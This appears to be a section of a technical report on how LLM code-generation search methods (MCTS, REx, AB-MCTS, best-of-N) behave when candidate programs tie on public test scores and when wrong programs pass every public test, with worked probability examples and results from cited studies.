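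### When every candidate fails every test

If every candidate fails every test, they all have the same row of zeros as results, and no method that uses only these results can tell them apart. Each candidate's sum is 0, and so is any weighted sum. Lexicase selection goes through the tests one at a time and keeps the candidates with the best result on each. Here all the candidates tie on every test, so none are removed and the algorithm chooses one at random. On the original two knapsack tests, it would select A and B equally often.

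The execution feedback can still differ. On test 1, B prints 12, which is more than any legal choice of items can be worth, so B must have broken a rule. A prints 9, which is the value of a legal choice but not of the best one.

*Refining Fitness Functions for Search-Based Program Repair* proposes a finer score that takes the output of failing tests into account. A simple version for the knapsack problem would add up the numerical errors. On the original two tests, A is off by 2 and 6, while B is off by 1 each time, so B correctly scores better. But with capacity 100 and items (1,5) and (99,50), A prints the correct answer, 55, and B prints 500, so adding a single test like this would put A far ahead.

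Another option is to compare what happens inside the programs as they run. de Souza, Le Goues and Camilo-Junior (2018), in *A Novel Fitness Function for Automated Program Repair*, recorded the values of variables that control loops and branches. In their example, a function that should recognise prime numbers wrongly accepts 125. One revision changes how a loop counter advances. The function still accepts 125, but the counter ends at 13 instead of 17, so a score based on these values can separate the two versions. A different value is not necessarily a step towards a correct program, and de Souza and colleagues acknowledged that fewer ties do not guarantee a better search. In their experiments on two sets of buggy programs, though, the repair system found more repairs with the finer score and needed fewer evaluations to find them.

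## Wrong programs that pass every public test

Ties also occur at the other end of the scale, where every program has a pass rate of 1. One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an older open model, wrote this:

```
return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The call to `int` cuts off decimals, so the function turns 2.5 into 2. The program passes all the original tests, which contain only whole numbers, but fails on HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with about 80 times as many tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives this example, along with a function that loses repeated words when it sorts them and one that is correct on small inputs but times out on large ones.

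A wrong program that passes every public test is pseudo-correct. It gets the same public score as a correct program, so a system that selects by that score has to pick between them arbitrarily. How often it picks a correct program depends on what fraction of the passing programs are correct.

### The chance that a passing program is correct

Suppose a model writes many programs for one problem, and a share p of them is correct. If the tests are valid, every correct program passes all of them. Each wrong program has its own probability q of passing a single test. If m tests are drawn independently from the same distribution, a wrong program passes all of them with probability q^m. The average over all wrong programs is E[q^m].

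A share p of all programs is then correct and passes, while a share (1 − p) · E[q^m] is wrong and passes. The chance that a passing program is correct is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

P(correct | passes m tests) = p / (p + (1 − p) · E[q^m])

Suppose 20% of the programs are correct. Of the wrong ones, 70% fail every test. The other 30%, the fragile programs, fail only on corner cases, so they pass an ordinary test 95% of the time. For three tests, E[q³] is 0.3 × 0.95³, or 0.257, and the formula gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.257), so 49% of the programs that pass all three tests are correct. The last row of the table uses corner-case tests instead, which the fragile programs pass only 30% of the time.

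| Tests passed | Chance that the program is correct |
|---|---|
| None run | 20% |
| 1 ordinary test | 47% |
| 3 ordinary tests | 49% |
| 30 ordinary tests | 80% |
| 3 corner-case tests | 97% |

The first test greatly raises the chance that a passing program is correct because it removes all the programs that always fail. Only correct and fragile programs are left, and each further ordinary test removes just one in twenty of the remaining fragile ones. It would take about 70 ordinary tests to reach the 97% that three corner-case tests give.

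Using the average q for every wrong program makes the calculation wrong. That average is 0.285 here, and 0.285³ is only 0.023, so the formula would give 92% after three ordinary tests instead of 49%. Using the average assumes that wrong programs fail at random, but most fail every test and the rest fail almost none.

The share of passing programs that are correct also depends on the model. With the same mix of wrong programs and three ordinary tests, it is 17% if p is 5% and 85% if p is 60%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for checkers of mathematical answers. If a fixed share of wrong answers passes, a larger share of a weaker model's accepted answers is wrong.

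The share of wrong programs that pass the public tests varies by model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, using the original tests to accept programs and HumanEval+ to decide which were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A plausible reason is that a strong model makes few gross mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are mostly in corner cases.

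Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong and found it lower for stronger models. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which was higher for the stronger model. Both results can hold because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%. With Iyengar's two rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's.

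On contest problems, the share of false passes can be much higher. For one of the AdverMCTS experiments, Li and colleagues collected programs that had passed all the public tests. Of these, 291 were pseudo-correct and, judging from the percentages in the paper, about 273 were correct. About half were therefore false passes, close to the 49% in the example, but the paper does not explain how the researchers chose the programs, so the ratio may not be typical.

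Recent models can also rely too much on sample tests. In *MExAS* (2026), a model called Sol had to find the rejected programs in a collection of contest submissions. Sol ran the submissions on the samples from the problem statements and generally did not review those that passed. It missed 197 of the 221 rejected submissions that passed every sample. Its script assigned a confidence of 0.94 to its verdict on unflagged submissions that had passed the samples.

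Private tests can also pass pseudo-correct programs, though less often. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that LeetCode's official judge rejected four of 216 programs that models had repaired and that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench.

### Showing the search more tests

Li and colleagues measured how much a search improves when it can use more of the tests. They ran a tree search over reasoning steps with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, leaving out the part of AdverMCTS that generates new tests. They kept the model and search algorithm fixed and changed the visible tests from five public tests to half of the hidden suite, and then to all of it.

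| Benchmark | Problems solved with 5 tests | Problems solved with the full suite |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 43.44% | 55.33% |
| TACO | 31.00% | 43.67% |

The gains of about 12 points are an upper bound on what extra tests could be expected to add to this search. In the full-suite setting, the search uses the same tests that the benchmark uses for grading, so any program it finds that passes them all is certain to be counted as correct. In practice, a developer would have to find or generate extra tests without access to the private ones, and some pseudo-correct programs would still pass.

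The experiment also changes several things at once. The visible tests determine both the values that steer the tree search and the program it submits at the end. The search also puts execution feedback into the prompt for the next reasoning step, so with the full suite the model gets feedback from hidden tests while it works. To isolate the effect of the final choice, the researchers could have run the search with five tests and used the full suite only to pick from the programs it found, but they did not report such a run.

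The results do not establish their conclusion that pseudo-correctness is the main bottleneck and that the search had already found correct programs but overlooked them. The search may have produced different programs with five tests than with the full suite, since the tests influence what the model writes. Even with the full suite, it failed on 45% of the APPS problems and 56% of the TACO problems, only about a fifth fewer failures on each benchmark than with five tests.

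### Why more samples stop helping

If a system's tests are weak, one response is to generate more programs. This makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but it also produces more wrong programs that pass. Suppose a system draws N programs independently, discards those that fail, and submits a random one of the rest. Let s be the share of programs that pass, which is p + (1 − p) · E[q^m]. The system submits a passing program unless all N fail, and that program is correct with probability p/s. The chance of a correct submission is therefore

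(p/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves a more general version that covers both mixtures of models and tests that sometimes reject correct programs. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the result approaches p/s, the posterior probability from the formula above. In the example with three ordinary tests, p is 0.2 and s is 0.406.

| Programs sampled | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the submitted one is correct |
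|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 49% |
| 20 | 99% | 49% |

After ten samples, the system almost certainly has a program that passes, and more samples do not change the fraction of passing programs that are correct. Best-of-N sampling by public pass rate has the same limit, because it also chooses at random among programs with a perfect score.

Stroebl and colleagues pointed out this ceiling in 2024. It implies that a weak model cannot match a strong one, however many programs it samples, if the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's passing programs are. In the example, any model with a single-sample accuracy above 49% would beat unlimited resampling from the first model.

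To see whether this happens with real models, the study drew at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, accepted those that passed the original tests, and checked them against HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On both benchmarks, the weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Even with unlimited samples, several models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

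Much of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems in the analysis, and on 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct, and the differences between models were larger on these problems. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the tasks are short functions and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o. The ceiling still applies to any model, because it follows from the arithmetic.

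#### When a wrong program has a cost

On a benchmark, a wrong submission usually scores the same as no submission, so continuing to sample does no harm. In real software, a hidden bug can be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this by subtracting a penalty for each wrong program submitted.

Their model divides problems into easy and hard, and they set its parameters from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+. Easy problems make up 58% of the total, and each attempt at one is correct with probability 0.87. For hard problems, the probability is 0.13. For both kinds, a quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. The system samples programs until one passes, then submits it.

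If the first attempt fails, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and on a hard problem, most passing programs are wrong. With these parameters, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the first pass comes on the second attempt and 42% if it comes on the third. So if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should give up after two attempts.

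The measured results showed a similar pattern. When the penalty for a wrong submission was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison. With smaller penalties, the best limit varied a good deal between models, and for some of them the share of wrong submissions rose only slowly with more attempts. The researchers could not explain the difference.

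#### Later results

Stroebl and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, and later research supports the basic argument. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding a correct answer from choosing it, and describes a finite test suite as a proxy that a wrong answer can pass. Still, most studies of best-of-N sampling assume an accurate checker, according to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025).

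Iyengar ran 80,403 programs by two Llama 3 models and Gemma-7B on the public tests and full test suites of CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems. For most problems, none of the wrong programs passed the public tests, but for a few problems a large share did. The ceiling is therefore close to 100% on many contest problems and much lower on some. Low accuracy in these experiments came mainly from problems that no model solved.

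This doesn't show that public contest tests are reliable for current models, because the three models in the experiment were weak by today's standards, and weak models tend to write wrong programs that fail every test. On CodeContests too, Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs passed more often.

He also showed that once one program for a problem has passed, more samples for that problem won't make the submission more likely to be correct, so a system can stop there. In simulations on CodeContests, this gave about the same accuracy with 5% to 25% less computation. When the system used the saved computation on problems that had no passing program yet, accuracy at the largest budget rose from 15.3% to 16.0%.

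### Correct programs that a search finds but does not submit

The difference between finding a correct program and choosing it can also hide improvements in a search algorithm. Light, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced Scattered Forest Search in *SFS*. This tree search starts from several programs and asks the model for a different direction of improvement before each revision. They compared it with simpler methods on 200 APPS problems, where each method could generate ten programs per problem with GPT-3.5. The middle column gives the share of problems for which at least one of the ten was correct, and the last column gives the share for which the method submitted a correct one.

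| Method | Found a correct program | Submitted a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| One program, revised repeatedly | 22.0% | 14.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 21.5% | 18.0% |
| Best-of-N | 23.0% | 19.5% |
| Scattered Forest Search | 32.5% | 20.5% |

Scattered Forest Search beat best-of-N by 9.5 percentage points on the share of problems for which it found a correct program, but by only 1 point on the share for which it submitted one. Most of the gain from better search was lost because the final program was chosen poorly.

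These methods used six tests per problem written by GPT-3.5, not the public tests from the problem statements. Some of the generated tests had wrong expected outputs, so a correct program can fail one and lose to a wrong program. The gap therefore reflects both pseudo-correct programs that pass and correct programs that fail.

On HumanEval, correct programs seem to have failed the generated tests more often than wrong programs passed them. Light and colleagues report that the generated tests were wrong in 33.75% of cases, and give 27.5% as the figure for correct programs that failed. If both percentages refer to the same total, wrong programs that passed made up about 6%. Real tests greatly reduced the gap.

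| Tests available during the search | Found a correct program | Submitted a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Six generated tests | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Three real tests | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| All the real tests | 90.2% | 89.0% |

Three valid tests reduced the gap between the share of problems with a correct candidate and the share with a correct submission from 6.5 points to 3.0. Correct submissions rose by 4.7 points, while problems with a correct candidate rose by only 1.2, so roughly three quarters of the improvement came from better choices of which candidate to submit. This may not hold for the AdverMCTS experiment, since HumanEval is much easier and the search on it started from generated tests instead of a small set of real ones.

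### Public tests as a gate

A few valid tests can be very useful for discarding wrong programs. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) introduced PlanSearch, in which a model writes observations about a problem, combines them into different plans, and turns each plan into a program. This typically produces 300 to 400 programs per problem. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, at least one of 200 submissions was correct for 77.0% of the problems. After removing every program that failed a public test, 20 submissions were enough to reach 77.1%.

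Filtering reduces the number of submissions, but the system still has to write and run the whole pool of programs before it can choose the 20. Like any pass@k figure, the 77.1% also depends on a perfect judge to identify a correct program, so a programmer who needs only one would still have to choose among those that passed the filter. Even so, filtering raised PlanSearch's accuracy with one submission well above that of unfiltered independent samples.

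By the posterior formula, if correct programs always pass, filtering multiplies their share by 1/s, where s is the fraction of all programs that pass. When one program in ten passes, the share of correct programs rises tenfold. AlphaCode's filter removed about 99% of its samples, which would increase the share roughly a hundredfold. The gain is largest when most wrong programs fail badly, as they do for a weak model or a hard problem. If nearly every program passes, the filter changes little.

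Li and colleagues' results for best-of-16 sampling with Qwen3-4B-Instruct show both the benefit and the limit.

| Benchmark and measure | One sample | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| APPS, hidden tests passed on average | 45.6% | 60.2% |
| APPS, problems solved | 25.7% | 36.3% |
| TACO, hidden tests passed on average | 42.4% | 57.8% |
| TACO, problems solved | 21.0% | 24.3% |

The share of hidden tests that the chosen programs passed rose by about 15 percentage points on both benchmarks, but the share of problems solved on TACO rose by only 3.3 points. The public tests filtered out many programs that failed almost everything, but the programs that replaced them often still failed some hidden tests.

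If the public tests are valid, only a perfect score matters for the final choice. A program that fails any of them is wrong, so a pass rate of 2/3 is no better than 0 when the aim is to submit a correct program. Partial scores can still help a search decide what to revise. They also matter for the final choice when some tests may be invalid, as with the generated tests in Scattered Forest Search, because requiring a program to pass every test would reject correct programs along with wrong ones.

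To choose among programs that pass every public test, a system needs other information, such as additional test results or the score of a reward model that reads the code. Some evidence suggests that the code itself contains clues to whether it is correct. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules on variable names, comments and line length, then compared correct programs with wrong ones that had passed the original HumanEval tests. The wrong programs broke the rules more often for every model and every rule.

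## How search behaves when candidates have the same score

At every step, a search algorithm uses public test scores to pick which branch or program to work on next. When all the options have the same score, it still has to pick one, so the choice depends on the language model's probabilities, the number of earlier attempts, or chance.

### One cycle of Monte Carlo tree search

Suppose a model proposes three plans for the knapsack problem. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the greedy method, 0.3 to dynamic programming, and 0.1 to taking the most valuable items first. Each plan is a branch at the root of the tree. The public tests are the original two, and both the greedy program and the dynamic program with the loop error fail them.

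AdverMCTS picks the branch with the highest Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n), where Q is the branch's estimated value, P is the model's probability for it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and n is the number of visits to the branch itself. Li and colleagues set c to 4.

1. Selection: every Q is 0 and no branch has any visits, so the search follows the plan with the highest probability, the greedy one.
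2. Expansion: the model adds a reasoning step to the plan, such as how to order items with equal ratios.
3. Simulation: the model writes a complete program from the plan, and the system runs it on the two tests. It fails both, so its pass rate is 0.
4. Backpropagation: the algorithm adds this 0 to the branch's record and raises n from 0 to 1.

Q is still 0 after the cycle, and only the visit counts have changed. As long as all three branches have the same Q, the rule picks the one with the largest P/(1 + n), because c and √N are also the same for all three.

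| Visits so far (n) | Greedy | Dynamic programming | Most valuable first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.017 |

The search works through these values from the largest down. The ten largest are those of at least 0.1, with six in the greedy column, three in the next and one in the last. Ten visits therefore split 6, 3 and 1, in proportion to the model's probabilities. (This is the D'Hondt method, which several countries use to divide parliamentary seats among parties.) Ten independent samples from the model would have split the same way on average, so the tree has done little except reduce random variation in the split. The greedy plan gets most of the visits, though no small correction can fix it.

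In RethinkMCTS, Li and colleagues use a slightly different exploration term, but it reduces in the same way. P is the model's score for how reasonable each of its own plans is, so when candidates tie, the search follows the model's opinion of its own plans. They also have the model rate any program that passes every public test, and they add this rating to the reward. The rating can separate programs that tie at 1, but programs that tie at 0 don't receive one.

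### The starting value of an unvisited branch

The 6, 3, 1 split requires unvisited branches to have the same Q as visited ones. They do if every program fails and unvisited branches start at 0, but not if programs pass.

Suppose the problem has one easy public test that programs from all three branches would pass. The search visits the greedy branch first and raises its Q to 1, while the other two branches keep their starting Q. If that starting value is 0, the greedy branch leads by 1 only because the search tried it first. The table shows how 16 visits would split, where N is the total number of visits to the three branches.

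| Starting value | c | Greedy | Dynamic programming | Most valuable first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

With c = 4, the exploration term soon makes up for the first branch's lead, though the third plan never gets a visit. With c = 1, the search stays on the first branch until the last visit. Giving unvisited branches a starting value of 1 avoids this, but when programs fail, every unvisited branch ranks above every visited one. The search may then have to try all the unvisited branches before returning to a visited one. The AdverMCTS paper does not give a starting value, although the choice can matter as much as c.

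The way an algorithm combines results also affects how long it stays on a branch. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* lists the maximum as the typical choice for code, and RethinkMCTS uses it, setting a branch's value, Q, to the best reward that any program below it has received. This suits a search that needs only one correct program. But if a branch produces one lucky pass followed by ten failures, its maximum stays at 1, while its average falls to 1/11. A single easy test can therefore keep the search on a branch for much longer under the maximum than under the average.

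### Thompson sampling in REx and AB-MCTS

Some systems choose at random, with better odds for more promising options. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each option's value, draws one number from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few attempts has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw by chance and is tried again.

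Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, introduced REx, which applies this to program revision. Each program is an option, and its value is the probability that one revision of it solves the problem. For a program with pass rate h and N unsuccessful revisions so far, REx draws from

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

where C sets the weight of the pass rate. The mean is (1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N); the paper's own formula for it has 2C in place of C, which is a misprint. A higher pass rate raises the mean, and each failed revision lowers it.

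If every program fails every test, each program's distribution is Beta(1, 1 + C + N), and programs differ only in N, the number of failed revisions. With C = 10, a program that REx has never revised beats one with five failed revisions 59% of the time. This mild preference does not depend on how close either program is to correct.

REx can also write a new program from scratch. The distribution for this option is Beta(1, 1 + N), where N is the number of drafts so far, so it starts out far more promising than any failing program. After ten failed drafts, it becomes Beta(1, 11), the same distribution that each of those drafts has before any revision. So when all scores are 0, REx tends to write new drafts for a while and then spreads its attempts roughly evenly.

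But if the greedy knapsack program passes one of three tests and the dynamic programming one passes none, REx with C = 10 picks the greedy program in 97% of direct comparisons. The two would become equally likely to be picked only after about 54 failed revisions of the greedy program and none of the other.

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS), which uses Thompson sampling to decide at each node whether to write a new program or refine an existing one. One version starts every option at Beta(0.5, 0.5) and, for each result r between 0 and 1, adds r to the first parameter and 1 − r to the second. After n results of 0, an option's distribution is Beta(0.5, 0.5 + n), with a mean of 0.5/(1 + n). If all results are 0, the options differ only in how many times they have been tried, as in REx.

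When all programs score 1, AB-MCTS moves towards options it has tried more, the opposite of what it does when all fail. This happens because an option's mean after n perfect results is (0.5 + n)/(1 + n), which rises from 0.75 after one result to 0.95 after nine. If the programs are pseudo-correct, the search therefore does more work on whichever branch passed first.

### Plateaus in hill climbing and genetic algorithms

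If all the revisions in a step of hill climbing score the same, the algorithm still has to pick one, typically the first in the list or one at random.

Suppose a pseudo-correct program is two revisions from correct. At each step the model proposes three revisions, only one of which brings the program closer to correct. Every candidate, including the correct program, passes all the public tests, so they all have the same score. If the search breaks ties at random, it picks the right revision one time in three at each step and follows the right path one time in nine.

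On a plateau at 0, the final step is easier because a correct program scores 1 while the rest score 0. Starting from a program two revisions from correct, the search then has to pick the right candidate by chance only once, and from three revisions away, twice. This fits Grishina and colleagues' experiments with SEIDR, in which the best score usually jumped straight from 0 to 1.

If an unhelpful revision leaves the program at the same distance from a correct one, the search can try again from there. Starting three revisions away, it would find a correct program after seven rounds on average, or 21 generated programs. A search that could measure the distance would need three rounds and nine programs. If each unhelpful revision instead takes the program one step further away, a search that chooses at random has only a one in four chance of getting two steps closer than where it started, even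 with unlimited rounds.

Some systems stop too early to cross a plateau. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested a revision loop that samples five revisions per round and keeps the best. The loop runs for up to ten rounds but stops early if the score hasn't improved for three in a row. If all scores were 0, it would stop after a few rounds, even if the current program were one revision away from a solution.

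When candidates have the same score, a genetic algorithm chooses parents among them at random. Suppose it draws ten parents, with replacement, from ten tied candidates, and only their offspring survive. Each candidate has a 35% chance of never being drawn (0.9¹⁰). The program closest to correct can therefore drop out of the population in one generation, even though no other program has a better score.

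### Stopping at the first full pass

Once a program passes every public test, no later program can have a higher pass rate. REx stops there and returns the program. As Iyengar showed for independent samples, stopping saves computation without lowering accuracy, unless the system has another way to choose among passing programs.

If the search continues after a program passes every public test, RethinkMCTS has no failures to describe in the prompt, so the model proposes the next step without feedback.

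A finer score can make it worthwhile to keep searching after finding an acceptable program. *ReMCTS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree search over complete programs that stores written diagnoses of failures and shows them to later branches. In one set of experiments, the search had no visible tests and scored programs using static checks, assertions written by the model and an LLM review. Making the search wait until the third of up to eight iterations before accepting a program, instead of letting it accept one in the first, improved results in seven of ten settings, and by an average of 1.55 percentage points across all ten. These scores can differ between two programs that both look acceptable, whereas programs that pass every public test all have the same pass rate.

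An inaccurate score can also make further search harmful. On Spider, a benchmark for translating questions into database queries, Chen and colleagues examined 37 cases in which their revision loop failed but choosing the best of the initial samples worked. In 15 of them, the loop had already found a correct query, then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

### Search methods compared at 16 rollouts

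In experiments, tree search with a few public tests usually does better than independent sampling, so ties don't fully explain how search behaves. In the AdverMCTS paper, Li and colleagues compared several methods at 16 rollouts with at most five public tests per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved with two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It leaves out AdverMCTS itself because that method generates extra tests.

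| Method | Searches over | Execution feedback in prompt | APPS, 4B | TACO, 4B | APPS, 8B | TACO, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | Nothing (independent samples) | No | 36.33 | 24.33 | 20.67 | 12.67 |
| LATS | Whole programs | Yes | 38.67 | 30.00 | 26.00 | 20.00 |
| Tree of Thoughts | Plans, then programs | No | 40.67 | 34.00 | 22.00 | 24.33 |
| PG-TD | Tokens | No | 42.00 | 35.00 | 24.33 | 23.33 |
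| MCTS over thoughts | Reasoning steps | Yes | 43.44 | 31.00 | 31.33 | 21.67 |
| RethinkMCTS | Reasoning steps | Yes | 43.67 | 33.67 | 31.67 | 25.33 |

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) has the model write a reflection on each failure and includes it in later prompts. Tree of Thoughts first branches into several plans and then writes several programs for each plan. Three of the averages differ by up to 0.7 points from those calculated from the paper's results by difficulty level.

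Every search method beat best-of-16 in every column, by 1.3 to 12.7 points. A lead in all twenty comparisons is unlikely to be luck, but the smaller gaps are weak evidence on their own because each column covers 300 problems. For example, LATS solved seven more APPS problems than best-of-16 with the 4B model.

Execution feedback could explain part of the gain, since it can differ between programs with the same score. With Qwen3-8B on APPS, the three methods that put feedback in the prompt did better than the two that did not. On TACO, however, Tree of Thoughts and PG-TD, which had no feedback, beat both LATS and MCTS over thoughts with either model, so feedback can't be the only cause.

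Searching over plans also seems to help. LATS and MCTS over thoughts both use feedback, but LATS branches on whole programs and MCTS over thoughts branches on reasoning steps. MCTS over thoughts scored about 5 points higher than LATS on APPS and 1 to 2 points higher on TACO. Different plans lead to different algorithms, while programs sampled from the same prompt often repeat one idea. The gain from Tree of Thoughts also suggests that variety matters, because its fixed two-layer structure produces several plans regardless of their scores.

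PG-TD beat best-of-16 by 4 to 11 points without searching over plans or feedback. Its pass rates may have guided it to better beginnings, or it may have gained just by trying different ones. Independent sampling wastes tokens on repetition. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) reports that 20% of prefix tokens in code generation are repeats from other samples. Its method lists distinct continuations without using test scores, and it outperformed repeated sampling at the same token budget.

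The comparison does not include a search that ignores the pass rate, so it cannot show how much the score itself contributes. The contribution of better tests is clearer. MCTS over thoughts gained 12 points on APPS from the full test suite, more than its 7-point lead over best-of-16.

### Searches that ignore the pass rate

Tang and colleagues included methods that ignore the pass rate. One of these, the fixed-width method, writes a set number of programs and revises each in turn, never revising the same program twice. Their greedy method always revises the program with the highest pass rate. With GPT-4 and up to 300 model calls per problem, REx solved the most problems overall. The fixed-width method came close to REx on the hardest APPS problems but was the worst method on the introductory ones.

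One explanation is that hard problems produce more ties, which makes scores less useful there. The researchers did not report how often programs tied, so the results do not prove this. Fixed width also did well on visual puzzles and badly on a software verification task, so difficulty may not explain the difference. REx's final lead over the other methods was usually modest, and its main benefit was finding solutions with fewer calls.

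*Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) replayed different search methods on the same recorded trees of revisions. AB-MCTS needed 14.6 revisions on average to reach a correct program, 12% fewer than the 16.5 needed by random choice. The pass rates came from full test suites, and the reduction would probably be smaller with scores from two or three public tests.

AB-MCTS has also done well when it scores programs on public tests alone. Misaki and colleagues ran it on CodeContests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and judged the final programs on the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, it beat both repeated sampling and standard MCTS for most budgets up to 128 model calls. With DeepSeek-V3, all the methods performed about equally up to 64 calls, and AB-MCTS did better beyond that. Standard MCTS always generated five children per expansion, while AB-MCTS could generate more first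 drafts. Its advantage may come from a better balance between new programs and revisions as well as from the pass rate.

### How accurate a score must be

Chen and colleagues varied the accuracy of the score directly. CodeLlama-13B, an older open model, wrote database queries and short Python programs for school mathematics problems. A discriminator, which scores candidates, guided three methods: re-ranking, which samples five complete programs and returns the one with the best score; the revision loop; and a tree search that adds one clause or line of code at a time.

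The researchers simulated discriminators of different quality by computing a score from the known correct answer, then replacing it with 1 minus the score at a chosen rate. When the score was right at most 80% of the time, tree search did worse than both of the other methods. It began to beat them at about 90%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, because it has to complete many unfinished programs to score them.

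A similar measure can be calculated for the report's example with three ordinary public tests. A correct program passes all three, as do 25.7% of wrong programs. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong program, the correct one scores higher 74.3% of the time, and the two tie otherwise. If a coin toss settles ties, choosing the program with the higher score is right 87% of the time, just under the 90% mark.

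This comparison is rough. The simulated errors reversed the score, so a wrong program could get 1 and a correct one 0, which is worse than a tie. The 90% threshold also comes from one weak model on tasks other than contest problems. The 87% applies to pairs that contain a correct program, but early in a search on a hard problem, every candidate is wrong, and the tests may be unable to rank them.

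Ties caused failures even when the simulated score was perfectly accurate. On Bird, a harder benchmark of database queries, the revision loop solved 32.7% of the problems and tree search solved 29.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers examined all 25 cases in which the revision loop succeeded and tree search failed, and found that in 12 of them tree search had picked the wrong partial program from several with the same score. This happened especially early in the search, when no correct program had appeared and every step had a score of 0. These cases are the most direct evidence that ties misdirect tree search, though there are few of them.

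With trained discriminators in place of the simulated ones, tree search did worse than re-ranking. With the strongest discriminator for queries, which also received the results of running them, re-ranking solved 70.3% of the Spider problems and tree search solved 67.5%. On Bird the figures were 23.7% and 21.7%, and tree search took about 266 seconds per problem, compared with 16 for re-ranking. When a wrong partial program received a high score, tree search rarely explored anything else.

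*When LLM Meets Tree Search* similarly concludes that tree search works best when the final answer can be checked reliably. It includes test-based code generation among such tasks and describes the reward as binary and reliable, which fits a full test suite better than two or three public tests. The survey also cites gains of 10% to 40% from tree search on mathematics and code, but these are relative to greedy decoding, which produces a single answer by choosing the most probable token at each step. Best-of-N sampling would be a stricter comparison because, like tree search, it uses extra computation.

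### Comparisons at equal cost

A rollout in a tree search usually takes more compute than an independent sample, because the model also has to write plans and read feedback. Sixteen rollouts of RethinkMCTS are therefore not equivalent to sixteen independent programs. The number of tokens used per rollout can also differ between two searches over plans. *LogitsCoder* (2026) reports higher accuracy than RethinkMCTS with fewer tokens at the same number of rollouts.

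*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) compares search methods on mathematics problems, using a reward model to score partial solutions. Each method gets the same number of output tokens per problem, with three budgets ranging from 10,000 to 30,000. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B over the three budgets.

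| Method | MATH500, hardest level | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 42.7% | 4.8% |
| Standard MCTS | 39.0% | 6.7% |
| AB-MCTS | 32.6% | 5.0% |
| Budget-Guided MCTS | 43.4% | 8.7% |

On MATH500, repeated sampling beat both existing tree searches. On AIME, a much harder set of competition problems, standard MCTS beat repeated sampling by about one problem out of 60. Only the researchers' own method, which explores widely at first and then concentrates on finishing its best solutions, beat repeated sampling on both. These experiments used a reward model instead of public tests, and its scores rarely tie. The results show that a tree search's advantage at equal rollouts can disappear at equal tokens, even when its scores are finer than pass rates.

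Wang and colleagues reported how many tokens ReMCTS and two simpler methods used on MBPP without visible tests. The simpler methods were Best-of-32, which chooses among 32 independent programs, and Reflexion-16, which revises a single program for up to 16 rounds.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, solved | Tokens per problem | Qwen3-32B, solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 64.17% | not given | 71.90% | not given |
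| Best-of-32 | 59.95% | 8,290 | 64.17% | 8,600 |
| Reflexion-16 | 62.30% | 15,777 | 69.09% | 11,072 |
| ReMCTS | 66.74% | 10,295 | 70.49% | 9,735 |

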